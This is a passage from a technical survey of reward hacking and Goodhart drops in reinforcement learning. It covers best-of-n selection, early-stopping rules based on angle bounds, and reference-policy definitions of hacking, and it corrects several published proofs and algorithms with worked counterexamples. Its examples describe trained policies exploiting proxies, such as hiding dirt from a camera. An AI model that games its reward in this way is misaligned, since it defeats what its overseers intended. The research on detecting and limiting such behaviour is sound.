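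Light-tailed errors can also cause a stall if their size depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with variance 4. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all the selected responses come from this noisy range, and within it selection favours values near 1. The average true value therefore approaches 1, not 0 as they state. Their conclusion still holds, because an exact proxy would have raised the average without limit.

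### Selecting the best of several samples

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that leave the model unchanged and select among its responses. The best known is best-of-n sampling, in which only the ranking of the proxy scores matters. They therefore replace each score by its rank u, the share of the model's responses that score lower. Ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the highest of n has the density n uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, the expected true reward is

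f(n) = ∫ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Their main theorem, which covers best-of-n and several related methods, states that for any bounded true reward, f either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.4 and 0.9 and for ranks above 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward rises from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.67 at n = 3, falls below 0.01 near n = 66, and then climbs towards 1 as responses ranked above 0.9999 begin to appear among the samples. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

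A narrower version is true for best-of-n. Integrating by parts and differentiating (with n treated as continuous) gives

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) uⁿ (−log u) du

Suppose the true reward r has a single peak as a function of proxy rank, rising up to some rank u* and falling above it. Dividing f′(n) by u*ⁿ does not change its sign. In the quotient, the positive contributions from ranks below u* shrink as n grows, while the negative ones from ranks above u* grow in size. The slope can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, so the best-of-n curve has at most one peak.

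The true reward does not always rise before it falls. In the toy example of Khalaf and colleagues, r(u) is proportional to uᵖ(1 − u), and f peaks at n = √(p(p + 1)). The peak is at about 12.5 samples when p = 12 but at 0.87 when p = 1/2, so with p = 1/2 the true reward falls as soon as there is more than one sample. Khalaf and colleagues predict an initial rise whenever r increases at the lowest ranks, but r also increases there when p = 1/2, where the true reward does not rise.

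In the three-action example, the actions from lowest to highest proxy reward are C, A and B, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.2. True reward therefore has a single peak in this order. Best-of-n sampling from the uniform policy gives true returns of 0.400, 0.444, 0.400 and 0.346 for n = 1 to 4, and the return approaches 0.20 as n grows. Thresholding, steepest ascent and exponential weights also end at 0.20, but their returns peak higher, at 0.60, 0.556 and 0.482 respectively.

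Khalaf and colleagues also use the theorem in HedgeTune, an algorithm that searches for the n at which the slope of f is zero. It needs true scores for a calibration sample. In the counterexample above, it could settle on the minimum near n = 66 instead of the peak. They first tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the proxy for the best responses, which made a decline inevitable. They then trained small proxy models on preferences from a larger reward model and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The best n avoided the decline in cases where the true reward rose and then fell, but the best choice was not to select at all when the proxy was misleading from the start.

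### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Cause | Course of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted features | Limited resources force trade-offs with attributes outside the proxy | Eventual fall; initial rise if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes |
| Heavy-tailed, independent errors | Extreme overestimates dominate the highest scores | With a threshold, a rise and a return to the starting level |
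| Heavy-tailed errors that grow as the goal shrinks | Extreme overestimates occur where the goal is lowest | In Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, a rise and a fall to the minimum |
| Selection among samples | The samples with the highest proxy ranks have lower true rewards | At most one peak, if true reward has one peak in proxy rank |

These explanations can be true at the same time. An omitted attribute may make errors largest where the true value is low, which may in turn make true reward decline at the highest proxy ranks. The selection account assumes this decline and derives its consequences, but does not explain why the proxy fails there.

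If errors are independent of true value, no method that only reweights samples in favour of higher proxy scores can lower the average true value below its starting level, however heavy the tail. In *Better Call Reward*, training spoiled far more legal answers than it corrected, which is hard to reconcile with independent errors. But training can fail for other reasons, so reweighting a fixed set of samples would be a cleaner test of independence.

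Replacing proxy scores with their ranks would test for heavy tails, because it removes extreme rewards from training with a KL penalty. It does not affect best-of-n sampling. If the true return no longer declined during training, the size of the extreme scores would be the likely cause of the original decline, but if it still declined, the cause would be the proxy's ranking. The decline persists in the three-action example, where rank-based proxy rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C still make the true return rise slightly before it falls to 0.20.

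Researchers could test for omitted features by measuring each valued attribute separately during training. If omitted features are the cause, the attributes outside the proxy should decline as those in it improve, and adding the declining ones to the proxy should delay or remove the drop. The test covers only attributes that someone has thought of and can measure. In the recommendation example, community well-being is the hardest of the four to measure.

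## When to stop optimising

Someone who trains on a proxy usually cannot observe the true return, so they cannot simply stop when it peaks. Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs only the proxy reward, the path of training and an upper bound Θ on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops training before the first step that would lower the return under any true reward within that bound.

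### The test for a single step

If a training step moves the occupancy measure from ω_A to ω_B at an angle φ to the projected proxy reward MR₁, the proxy return rises by ‖MR₁‖ cos φ per unit of distance.

A true reward within Θ of the proxy can fall only if φ + Θ is greater than 90 degrees. In that case at least one does fall, namely the proxy rotated by Θ directly away from the movement. The condition is the same as cos φ < sin Θ. Multiplying both sides by ‖MR₁‖ gives Theorem 1 of the paper. Some true reward within the bound has a lower return at B than at A if and only if

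(J₁(π_B) − J₁(π_A)) / ‖ω_B − ω_A‖ < sin Θ ‖MR₁‖

The test applies to any two policies, whichever algorithm produced them. The occupancy measures need not sum to 1, because the factor 1 − γ cancels on the left side.

Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for bounds of up to 180 degrees, but it is true only up to 90. With a bound of 180 degrees, the true reward could be the exact opposite of the proxy, so every step that raises the proxy return would lower the true return. But the threshold would be zero, so the test would detect none of these falls.

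### The algorithm

The algorithm is steepest ascent from the uniform policy with one extra test:

1. Project the proxy reward and compute the threshold, sin Θ ‖MR₁‖.
2. Find the steepest available direction. Stop if the proxy return does not rise in it, or rises at a rate below the threshold.
3. Otherwise, follow this direction to the next face and return to step 2.

The published pseudocode reverses the inequality in step 2, in both the first version and the conference version, so its loop continues while the rate is at most the threshold. In the three-action example, this error alone would keep training at the uniform policy. The pseudocode also uses the length of the unprojected reward (1.28) instead of the projected reward (0.748). With both errors, training would run until it reached "always B".

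With the correct condition and a bound of 60 degrees, the threshold is 0.866 × 0.748 = 0.648. The proxy return rises by 0.748 per unit of distance on the first segment and by 0.141 on the second. Training therefore stops at the bend, (4/9, 5/9, 0), where the true return peaks at 0.556.

In the mirror case, where the true rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.2 for C, the rule stops at the same point and misses a rise to 1.00. No rule that uses only the proxy and the angle can distinguish the two cases.

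### How early the rule stops

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Karwowski and colleagues, one commenter guessed that the rule would stop too early to be useful. The commenter gave the example of a video game in which the proxy rewards Mario for moving right. Early training on this proxy makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so it also raises the return under a reward for falling into pits. Later training teaches Mario to jump over the pit, and that return falls. To prevent this fall in return, the rule would have to stop training before the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can exclude rewards so opposed to the proxy.

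Once the path has reached some faces, it can only follow the part of MR₁ that these faces permit, and its rate is the length of that part. For an angle bound Θ, the rule therefore stops as soon as the faces block more than a share cos² Θ of the squared length of MR₁. This share is 97% for a bound of 10 degrees, 75% for 30 degrees, 25% for 60 degrees and 3% for 80 degrees.

In the three-action example, the first edge blocks 96% of the proxy, so every bound above 10.9 degrees stops training there. In a large environment, one face usually blocks only a small part of the proxy, and training can continue past many faces if the bound is tight. If the bound is close to 90 degrees, the commenter's guess would probably be right.

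Optimisation also stops early when it starts close to a face. If the initial policy in the three-action example takes C only 1% of the time, steepest ascent stops at the edge after a very small gain. On the exponential-weights path, where the true return falls from the start, the initial rate is 0.25, so applying the rule correctly stops optimisation before the first step.

Starting from the uniform policy, the exponential-weights path fails the test when b reaches about 1.92, exactly where the true return peaks at 0.482. The two points coincide because the true reward lies on the bound and is the first reward within it whose return falls.

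### What the rule guarantees

If the bound is correct, no possible true reward decreases at any step before the stop. This follows from Theorem 1 alone and holds for any training algorithm.

Corollary 1 of the paper makes the stronger claim that, if the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case return of any policy on the path. The worst case is the lowest return under any reward that lies within the bound and has a projection of a given length. This is meaningful only if returns are measured from a fixed baseline, such as the starting policy's return, because otherwise subtracting a constant from a reward could make its return arbitrarily low. Karwowski and colleagues give no separate proof of the corollary.

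If the rule stops at the first bend in the path, the policy it stops at has the best worst case among all policies, not only those on the path. Until that bend, the path runs parallel to MR₁, so all rewards at the full angle Θ have gained the same amount, and no reward within the bound has gained less. Steepest ascent follows the available direction closest to the proxy. If one of the rewards at the full angle falls even in that direction, at least one of them falls in every other available direction as well.

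The claim can fail at a later bend. Suppose a robot starts each run in room 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, and stays there. In each room it chooses between two actions, and the proxy gives the first action an advantage of 0.3 in rooms 1 and 2 and 0.2 in room 3. Starting from the uniform policy, steepest ascent settles the choice in room 1, then in room 2, then in room 3, and the proxy rises at rates of 0.332, 0.255 and 0.141 on the three segments. With a bound of 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.166. The rule therefore stops before the last segment, when the robot takes the first action 75% of the time in room 3.

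| True advantage of the first action (rooms 1, 2, 3) | Gain in true return at the stop | Gain at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.135, 0.09 | 0.064 | 0.075 |
| 0.33, 0.33, −0.04 | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| Lowest gain under any reward within 30 degrees | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Both rewards in the table are 30 degrees from the proxy. The rule stops before the last segment because the second reward's return would fall there. But at that point the first reward has gained less, so it sets the worst case, and its return would have kept rising. Training to the end would therefore have increased the guaranteed gain by about 5%. The rule stops at the last point before the return of some possible true reward declines, which need not be the point with the best guarantee.

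### The best worst case over all policies

Proposition 4 drops the path and looks for the policy with the best worst case anywhere in the polytope. Let x be the difference between a policy's occupancy measure and that of the baseline. Split it into a part along MR₁, of length x∥, and a part at right angles to it, of length x⊥. For any policy with a higher proxy return than the baseline, the lowest gain under any reward within the bound is

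‖MR₁‖ (x∥ cos Θ − x⊥ sin Θ)

if all rewards have the same projected length as the proxy. Dividing by cos Θ turns this into the gain in proxy return minus a penalty:

J₁(π) − J₁(baseline) − κ x⊥, with κ = tan Θ ‖MR₁‖

The penalty applies to movement that does not raise the proxy return, since the true reward may point in the opposite direction. The penalty is zero when the bound is zero and grows without limit as the bound approaches 90 degrees.

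The worst case is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is concave and every local maximum is also a global one. A standard optimisation method will therefore not get stuck at an inferior policy. The paper says "convex", but convexity would not support its conclusion.

In the three-action example, the two rewards at exactly 60 degrees are the true reward and its mirror image. The policy with the best worst case therefore maximises the smaller of a + 0.2b and b + 0.2c. This policy is (4/9, 5/9, 0), the same one the stopping rule finds, and its worst case is 0.556. In the three-room example, the policy with the best worst case takes the first action about 94% of the time in room 3 and always in the other two rooms. It lies on the last segment, which the stopping rule excludes.

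The printed formula uses the whole occupancy measure instead of the difference x. This adds a fixed component at right angles to the proxy and weakens the penalty for small deviations. In the three-action example, it would move the optimum to about (0.40, 0.60, 0), where the true return is 0.52. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive an objective of the same form from a bound on correlation instead of an angle in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

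### A bound on the lost return

Stopping early can forgo true return, and Proposition 5 is meant to limit how much. Suppose both projected rewards have length 1 and are at an angle θ. If steepest ascent starts at π₀ and reaches πₙ, and π* is the best policy under the true reward, the proposition states that

J₀(π*) − J₀(πₙ) ≤ D − ‖ωₙ − ω₀‖ cos θ

where D is the diameter of the polytope, the largest distance between any two occupancy measures.

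In the three-action example, the loss over the complete run exceeds the bound. The diameter is √2, and "always B" is 0.816 away from the uniform policy, so the bound is 1.414 − 0.408 = 1.01. After rescaling the rewards to length 1, the actual loss is 0.80/0.748 = 1.07.

The proof assumes that the true return has risen by the distance travelled times cos θ. This is true on the first segment, where the path follows MR₁, so the bound holds for every policy up to and including the first bend. The bound also holds for any later policy whose displacement from the start makes an angle of at most θ with the true reward. For other policies, replacing cos θ with cos(θ + φ) gives a valid bound, where φ is now the angle between the displacement from the start and the proxy. For "always B", φ is 49.1 degrees and the corrected bound is 1.68.

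Even where the original bound holds, it is not very informative. At the stopping point in the three-action example, the bound is 1.21, while the actual loss is 0.59 and the best and worst possible true returns differ by only 1.34.

### The cost of stopping in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and training method they had used to estimate how often drops occur. They applied it to successive policies at increasing optimisation pressure and gave it the actual angle between each proxy and the true reward. No drops remained, but numerical instability left 320 cases without a usable value.

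The absence of drops confirms that the implementation works, but it is not independent evidence for the rule, because Theorem 1 already guarantees it when the angle is correct. The experiments are more informative about the cost:

| Environment | Mean loss of true reward | Median | Middle half of cases | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | 13% to 72% | 14% |
| Gridworld, zero reward along a path | 41% | 36% | 8% to 70% | 62% |
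| Gridworld, other rewards | 29% | 21% | 4% to 46% | 21% |
| TreeMDP | 20% | 10% | 0% to 36% | 49% |
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% | 0% to 15% | 43% |

These figures are for maximal causal entropy. Under Boltzmann rationality, the means and medians differ from these by at most about two percentage points. Stopping gained true reward in some cases, so the losses are apparently measured against complete optimisation of the proxy. The rule lost about 26% on average over all cases, and every kind of environment had some cases in which it lost almost everything. In the random environments, the typical loss was close to zero, and a minority of cases account for most of the mean. Losses were smaller when the angle was small.

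Stopping often reduced reward even when there was a drop to avoid. For the cases with a positive drop height, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the lost reward as 0.388 minus 1.863 times the drop height. The line explains only 23% of the variance. It implies that stopping increases reward only if the drop height exceeds about 0.21, and most drops are much smaller than that.

The stopping rule gives up some average true return to protect against the worst case. If every true reward at an angle Θ from the proxy is equally likely, their average is a positive multiple of the projected proxy. The average true return therefore rises on every step that raises the proxy return, and someone who cared only about the average would have no reason to stop early. In the three-action example, the true reward and its mirror image both give 0.556 at the stop. At the end of the path they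 give 0.20 and 1.00, an average of 0.60.

Karwowski and colleagues overstate how pessimistic the rule is. They write that continuing past the stop would almost surely lower exactly one of the possible true rewards and raise most of the others. This is roughly right when a smooth path has only just failed the test, but at a sharp bend many rewards can fall at once. On the second segment of the three-action example, the return falls for 41% of the reward directions within 60 degrees of the proxy.

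In the paper's three-state example, the rule stops training with the most distant proxy at the second bend, where the true return peaks at 0.224. With the next most distant proxy, it stops too early. If the five proxies are evenly spaced, this proxy is 35.5 degrees from the true reward, and the rule stops training at a true return of 0.257, although finishing would have led to the best policy, with a true return of 0.273.

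Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that stopped policies also tend to be highly random, because steepest ascent reaches a new face only when the probability of some action drops to zero. In the three-action example, the robot still hides the dirt in five out of nine cases. The guarantee covers only the expected return, so individual runs can still go badly.

### Estimating the angle

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the angle exactly. Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to bound it. If the proxy comes from reward learning, the learning algorithm and the amount of training data may indicate how accurate it is. If experts can evaluate the true reward at some expense, their judgements can provide a direct estimate.

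In an environment with one state, the cosine of the projected angle is the ordinary correlation between the two rewards over actions drawn uniformly at random. Suppose experts score 100 such actions and find a correlation of 0.5, which gives an angle of 60 degrees. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.34 to 0.63, or angles of 51 to 70 degrees. A cautious designer would use 70 degrees and stop training once the faces block 12% of the proxy, instead of the 25% for 60 degrees.

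With several states, the estimate must first remove the effects of potential shaping. *STARC* describes a method that avoids the projection matrix. It takes any fixed policy, estimates the expected future reward V(s) from each state, and replaces R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − V(s) + γ E[V(s′)]

This is practical whenever V is easy to approximate. However, the resulting vectors and the angle between them generally differ from those obtained by projection. In the three-action example, using "always A" as the fixed policy gives an angle of 52.7 degrees instead of 60. A bound on this angle may therefore not be valid for Theorem 1.

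The sampling distribution is a more serious difficulty. A high test score shows only that the proxy is accurate on data like the test set, and *STARC* notes that optimisation changes the distribution. The projected angle weights all state-action pairs equally, so experts would also have to judge many pairs that no sensible policy visits. For a language model, nearly all pairs would be meaningless strings, and expert judgements of these are hard to obtain and are weak evidence of quality. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors acknowledged that many of the numbers the method needs are "quite hard to approximate".

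The effect of a wrong bound depends on the direction of the error. If the bound is larger than the actual angle, training may stop too early, but it still avoids every drop. If the bound is too small, the guarantee disappears, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all. In the three-action example, steepest ascent runs to "always B" only if the bound is below 10.9 degrees. On the exponential-weights path, errors in both directions have milder effects:

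| Bound | b at the stop | True return at the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30° (too small) | 3.5 | 0.46, after the peak |
| 60° (correct) | 1.9 | 0.48, at the peak |
| 80° (too large) | 0.8 | 0.46, before the peak |

### Estimating the occupancy measures

The rule also needs the distance between successive occupancy measures. In a small environment, a linear system gives them exactly:

ω = (1 − γ)(I − γΠT)⁻¹ Πμ

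Here T contains the transition probabilities and Π the policy's action probabilities. (The paper leaves out γ inside the brackets, but the matrix has no inverse without it.) For large environments, Karwowski and colleagues suggest approximating this solution or estimating the occupancy measures from sample runs, which may take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

Sampling noise makes the distance look larger than it is. If the estimate for each policy uses N independently sampled state-action pairs, the squared distance is too large by up to 2/N on average. For two policies 0.01 apart, the noise from 20,000 samples each can double the estimated squared distance and reduce the measured rate by about 30%. This error leads to stopping too early, which is safer than stopping too late. Noise in the estimated proxy gain can raise or lower the measured rate, so it can also delay stopping.

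### Improving the proxy instead of stopping

Reaching the stopping point can also be a reason to collect more information about the true reward. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe a scheme that assumes an expensive source of better reward estimates. Each query returns a new proxy and a smaller bound on its angle to the true reward, and the bounds approach zero with repeated queries. Training follows steepest ascent as before. When the next step fails the test, the algorithm queries the source until a step passes, then continues with the improved proxy. A co-author described this on LessWrong as the main use of the paper's results.

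In the three-action example, the first query comes at (4/9, 5/9, 0), where the only remaining question is whether removing dirt is better than hiding it. Suppose the source returns the proxy (1, 0.5, 0) with a bound of 25 degrees, and the proxy is actually 19 degrees from the true reward. The best direction now leads towards A at a rate of 0.354, which is above the threshold of 0.299, so training continues to "always A" and a true return of 1.00. In the mirror case, a similarly accurate answer would lead to "always B", which also has a true return of 1.00 there. The scheme can recover the return lost under the plain rule, and it needs no expert judgements before the first bend.

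The printed algorithm needs two corrections. Its inner loop compares the angle with the product of the occupancy measure and the direction, instead of applying the test of Theorem 1. The algorithm also does not recompute the direction after the proxy changes.

Even with these corrections, Proposition 6 does not hold, because the scheme can end at a policy that is not the best under the true reward. Suppose the first proxy in the three-action example is (0, 1, 0) and the true reward is (1, 0.9, 0), 65 degrees away. Steepest ascent goes straight from the uniform policy to "always B", so no step fails the test. The proxy return cannot rise further at that corner, so the algorithm ends without making a query. The true return of "always B" is 0.90, while "always A" would give 1.00. Theorem 1 rules out harmful steps, but it does not guarantee that the final policy is optimal. One remedy is to keep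 querying at the final corner until it is optimal under every reward within the bound. If two policies are equally good under the true reward, this may never happen, and the algorithm would have to accept a small possible loss.

### Stopping without an angle

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) limits optimisation without estimating an angle, by stopping a language model's training when a detector flags reward hacking. The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and two datasets, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, with GPT-4 judging which responses were better. Stopping this way did substantially better than training to the end on the standard reward model, and also better than training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. The paper attributes the advantage over the penalty to the way the penalty restricts the policies that training can reach. Such a detector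 is much easier to apply to a language model than a bound on the projected angle, but it offers no guarantee against hacking that it fails to recognise. GPT-4 also identified hacking in the experiments, so its errors could affect both the detector's apparent accuracy and the measured benefit of stopping.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) limits the system's capabilities instead of the length of training. In its model, designers can communicate only a limited number of bits about the true reward. A sufficiently capable system that maximises the resulting proxy causes a catastrophe, unless the number of bits is astronomically large. But for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently limited system improves on the present level, provided that some policies chosen without information about the reward are better than others. This result, which the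 paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", establishes that a useful limit exists. The rule of Karwowski and colleagues also locates one, but requires a bound on the angle.

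## Reward hacking defined relative to a reference policy

The projected angle is hard to bound because it weights every state-action pair equally, including pairs that no sensible policy visits. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the two rewards only on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as a model of human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

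### Two demands on a definition

Informally, reward hacking means optimising a proxy and getting a poor true return as a result. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a formal definition must do two things.

A definition of reward hacking has to separate reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards. Optimising the true reward multiplied by −1 lowers the true return, for example, but nobody would consider that reward a proxy. Unhackability is too strict a criterion, because over the set of all policies, only rewards that rank the policies identically are unhackable. Work on robust decision processes limits how far the two rewards may differ at any state-action pair. Laidlaw and colleagues also reject this criterion, because realistic proxies can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

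A definition also has to set a threshold for failure. A language model that produces nonsense after training has clearly hacked its reward, but one that produces mediocre answers may not have. Laidlaw and colleagues found little earlier work on where to set this threshold.

A reference policy can define both where a proxy should track the true reward and when optimising that proxy counts as reward hacking. Designers usually have some typical behaviour in mind and choose a reward that tracks their aims there. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow as long as cars drive roughly as people do. The reference policy's true return is also the threshold for reward hacking, because if training ends with a lower true return, the designers would have done better to keep the reference policy.

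### The definition

A proxy is an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward, over state-action pairs visited by the reference policy, is r, with r above zero:

r = E_ref[ (R₁(s, a) − J₁(π_ref)) (R₀(s, a) − J₀(π_ref)) ] / (σ₁ σ₀)

Here E_ref is the average over pairs drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the proxy and the true reward over the same pairs. Pairs that the reference policy never visits don't affect r, so the two rewards can differ on those pairs by any amount.

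*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy π optimised for an r-correlated proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy:

J₀(π) < J₀(π_ref)

The proxy is *hackable* if this inequality holds for at least one policy that maximises the proxy return. This differs from the definition used by Skalse and colleagues, which applies "hackable" to a pair of rewards and involves no reference policy.

The phrase "optimised for" can be read in more than one way. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take it to mean that the policy has a higher proxy return than the reference policy. On this reading, a training run that lowers both returns has failed but is not a case of hacking.

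With one state and a uniform reference policy, r is the cosine of the projected angle. In the three-action example, r is 0.5, but fully optimising the proxy leads to the policy "always B". This policy has a true return of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the uniform policy, so the proxy is hackable.

The proxy (0.1, 1, 0) also leads to "always B", but its correlation with the true reward is −0.24. The definition does not count this failure as reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. The camera that cannot distinguish removed dirt from hidden dirt, with proxy rewards (1, 1, 0), is a less clear case. Its proxy has a correlation of 0.65 with the true reward, and "always B" is one of many optimal policies, so the proxy is hackable. Yet steepest ascent and exponential weights both end at an even mixture of A and B, with a true return of 0.60, so a hackable proxy need not cause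 hacking in a particular training run.

### Checks in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in four realistic environments and a gridworld. In each, they sampled state-action pairs from a reference policy and compared the proxy and true rewards. They then trained a policy on the proxy alone. The last column gives the reference policy's true return and the trained policy's median true return over five random seeds.

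| Environment | Reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Imitates a standard model of human driving | Short commute times | Average speed | −2,280 → −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies | Includes the political cost of restrictions | Omits the political cost | −12.3 → −29.6 |
| Glucose monitoring | Imitates a conventional insulin controller | Low health risk for the patient | Low cost of insulin | −72,600 → −599,000 |
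| Language-model training | Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned on example answers | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | 16.4 → 9.2 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | Trained on the true reward, then made to act randomly 10% of the time | Number of watered tomatoes | Adds a reward for standing at a sprinkler, where all tomatoes appear watered | 5.9 → 2.4 |

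The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under all five reference policies. After training, the correlation broke down and the true return fell well below the reference policy's. The trained policies mostly reached state-action pairs with high proxy reward and low true reward that the reference policy rarely visited. In traffic control, for example, as in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, a car stayed on the on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

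These results show that the definition covers cases people already regard as reward hacking. They are weaker evidence that it excludes the right cases, because all five environments were known or expected to produce hacking. Outside language-model training, Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training settings partly to ensure that hacking occurred. A stronger test would include proxies people consider sound and rewards they consider unrelated to the goal.

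The language-model result is also limited because its "true" reward is a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on that reward for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

### Goodhart drops without hacking

Reward hacking depends on whether the true return ends below that of the reference policy, while a Goodhart drop only requires it to fall after rising during optimisation. Suppose the true rewards in the three-action example are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, with the same proxy as before. The correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the uniform policy is 0.83. On the path of steepest ascent, the true return starts at 0.533, rises to 0.778 at the bend and falls to 0.600 at "always B". This is a Goodhart drop of 0.18, but it is not reward hacking, because the final policy still has a higher true return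 than the reference policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a stricter threshold for a related term. It calls a proxy *misspecified* if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true return than the best possible policy. The proxy in this variant is misspecified, since "always A" would give 1.00. The right threshold depends on whether the designers want to know if training did harm or if it fell short of the best possible return.

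Even when a Goodhart drop ends in reward hacking, the drop begins first. On the exponential-weights path of the original example, the true return peaks when b is about 1.9 but doesn't fall below the reference policy's until b is almost 5.5. Between those values, the correlation has already broken down, but there is no reward hacking yet. Someone who watched only for a true return below the starting value would notice the problem late.

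### A high correlation with opposite rankings

In environments with more than one state, a weakness of r is that, unlike the projected angle, it counts differences in reward that no policy can influence. A constructed example, not taken from Laidlaw and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be.

An episode has two steps and no discounting. The policy chooses between actions a and b in the first state and has only one available action in the second.

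| | Action a | Action b | Forced action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 11 | 9 | −10 |
| Proxy reward | 9 | 11 | −10 |
| Share of time under the uniform policy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both rewards average zero under the uniform policy. Their covariance is (99 + 99)/4 + 100/2 = 99.5, and each has a variance of (121 + 81)/4 + 100/2 = 100.5. The correlation is therefore 99.5/100.5, or about 0.99.

Even so, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Averaged over the two steps, "always a" has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of −0.5, while "always b" has the reverse. The projected angle is 180 degrees. Starting from the uniform policy, every improvement in the proxy return lowers the true return by the same amount, until the true return has fallen from 0 to −0.5. Under the definition, this counts as reward hacking of an excellent proxy, although the proxy is equivalent to the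 true reward multiplied by −1, which the first demand was meant to exclude.

The correlation is high because both rewards are large and positive in the first step and large and negative in the second. The agent's actions don't affect this difference. Potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the ranking of policies, can remove it. Giving the second state a potential of −10 turns the true rewards into 1, −1 and 0 and the proxy rewards into −1, 1 and 0. Their correlation is then −1, so the proxy no longer qualifies.

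Other potentials give other values. If a potential leaves the forced action with a reward of −x under both functions, the correlation is

r = (x² − 0.5) / (x² + 0.5)

which can take any value from −1 up to, but not including, 1. The definition can therefore give different verdicts on two descriptions of the same task.

Shaping can also disqualify a perfect proxy. With the original true rewards and proxy rewards of −9 for a, −11 for b and 10 for the forced action, each policy's true and proxy returns are equal, but the correlation between the two rewards is −0.99. A proxy of 10, 10 and −10 gives every policy the same return, so it doesn't indicate which action to choose, yet its correlation with the true reward is 0.998.

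### How much this matters for designed proxies

Designers are unlikely to choose a proxy as perverse as the one in the two-step example. They usually pick a quantity because they expect that actions which increase it will help. A complete reversal also requires the two rewards to match on almost everything the policy cannot change and to differ on what it can change.

A milder version of the problem is much more plausible. According to Liu and colleagues, the two traffic rewards share terms for acceleration and the distance between cars, and the two pandemic rewards share terms for infections, the level of restrictions and the smoothness of changes. Outside conditions can also affect both rewards. A congested road reduces average speed and lengthens commutes whatever the few automated cars do, and an epidemic grows or shrinks partly for reasons unrelated to the restrictions. Some of the correlation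 probably comes from such common influences, so a high r may exaggerate how well the proxy ranks the available actions.

The same issue arises in language-model training, where the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Suppose that differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance of each reward, and that the two rewards' averages for each prompt are perfectly correlated. If the rewards are uncorrelated among responses to the same prompt, r is 0.80 even though the proxy is useless for choosing a response.

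Learned proxies can have the opposite problem. The usual preference model depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt does not affect the fit. A reward model may therefore contain arbitrary offsets that lower r without making the model worse at ranking responses to the same prompt.

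A simple remedy is to correlate *advantages* instead of rewards. The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the reference policy, minus the expected return from following the reference policy throughout. It equals the standardised reward from *STARC* with the reference policy as the fixed policy, so shaping does not affect it. In the two-step example, the advantages are 1, −1 and 0 for the true reward and −1, 1 and 0 for the proxy, so their correlation is −1. For the proxy with the same returns as the true reward, the correlation is 1.

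This correlation also predicts whether the true return rises at the start of training. If training begins at the reference policy and multiplies each action's probability by exp(b × proxy advantage), the initial slope of the true return with respect to b is E_ref[A₀A₁]. A positive correlation of advantages therefore guarantees an initial rise, but a positive r does not. The two correlations are equal in the three-action example, which has only one state. That example also shows that the remedy does not make a proxy safe to optimise fully. The remedy also requires estimates of the expected future reward under both reward functions.

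### The choice of reference policy

Both the correlation and the threshold depend on the reference policy. In the three-action example, the rewards and the final policy can stay the same while the verdict changes. "Always B" has a true return of 0.20 in every row:

| Reference policy | r | True return of the reference policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.40 | Hackable |
| A and C equally often, B once in a million times | nearly 1 | 0.50 | Hackable |
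| B and C equally often, never A | 1 | 0.10 | Not hackable |
| C 1% of the time, A and B equally often otherwise | −0.64 | 0.59 | Not an r-correlated proxy |

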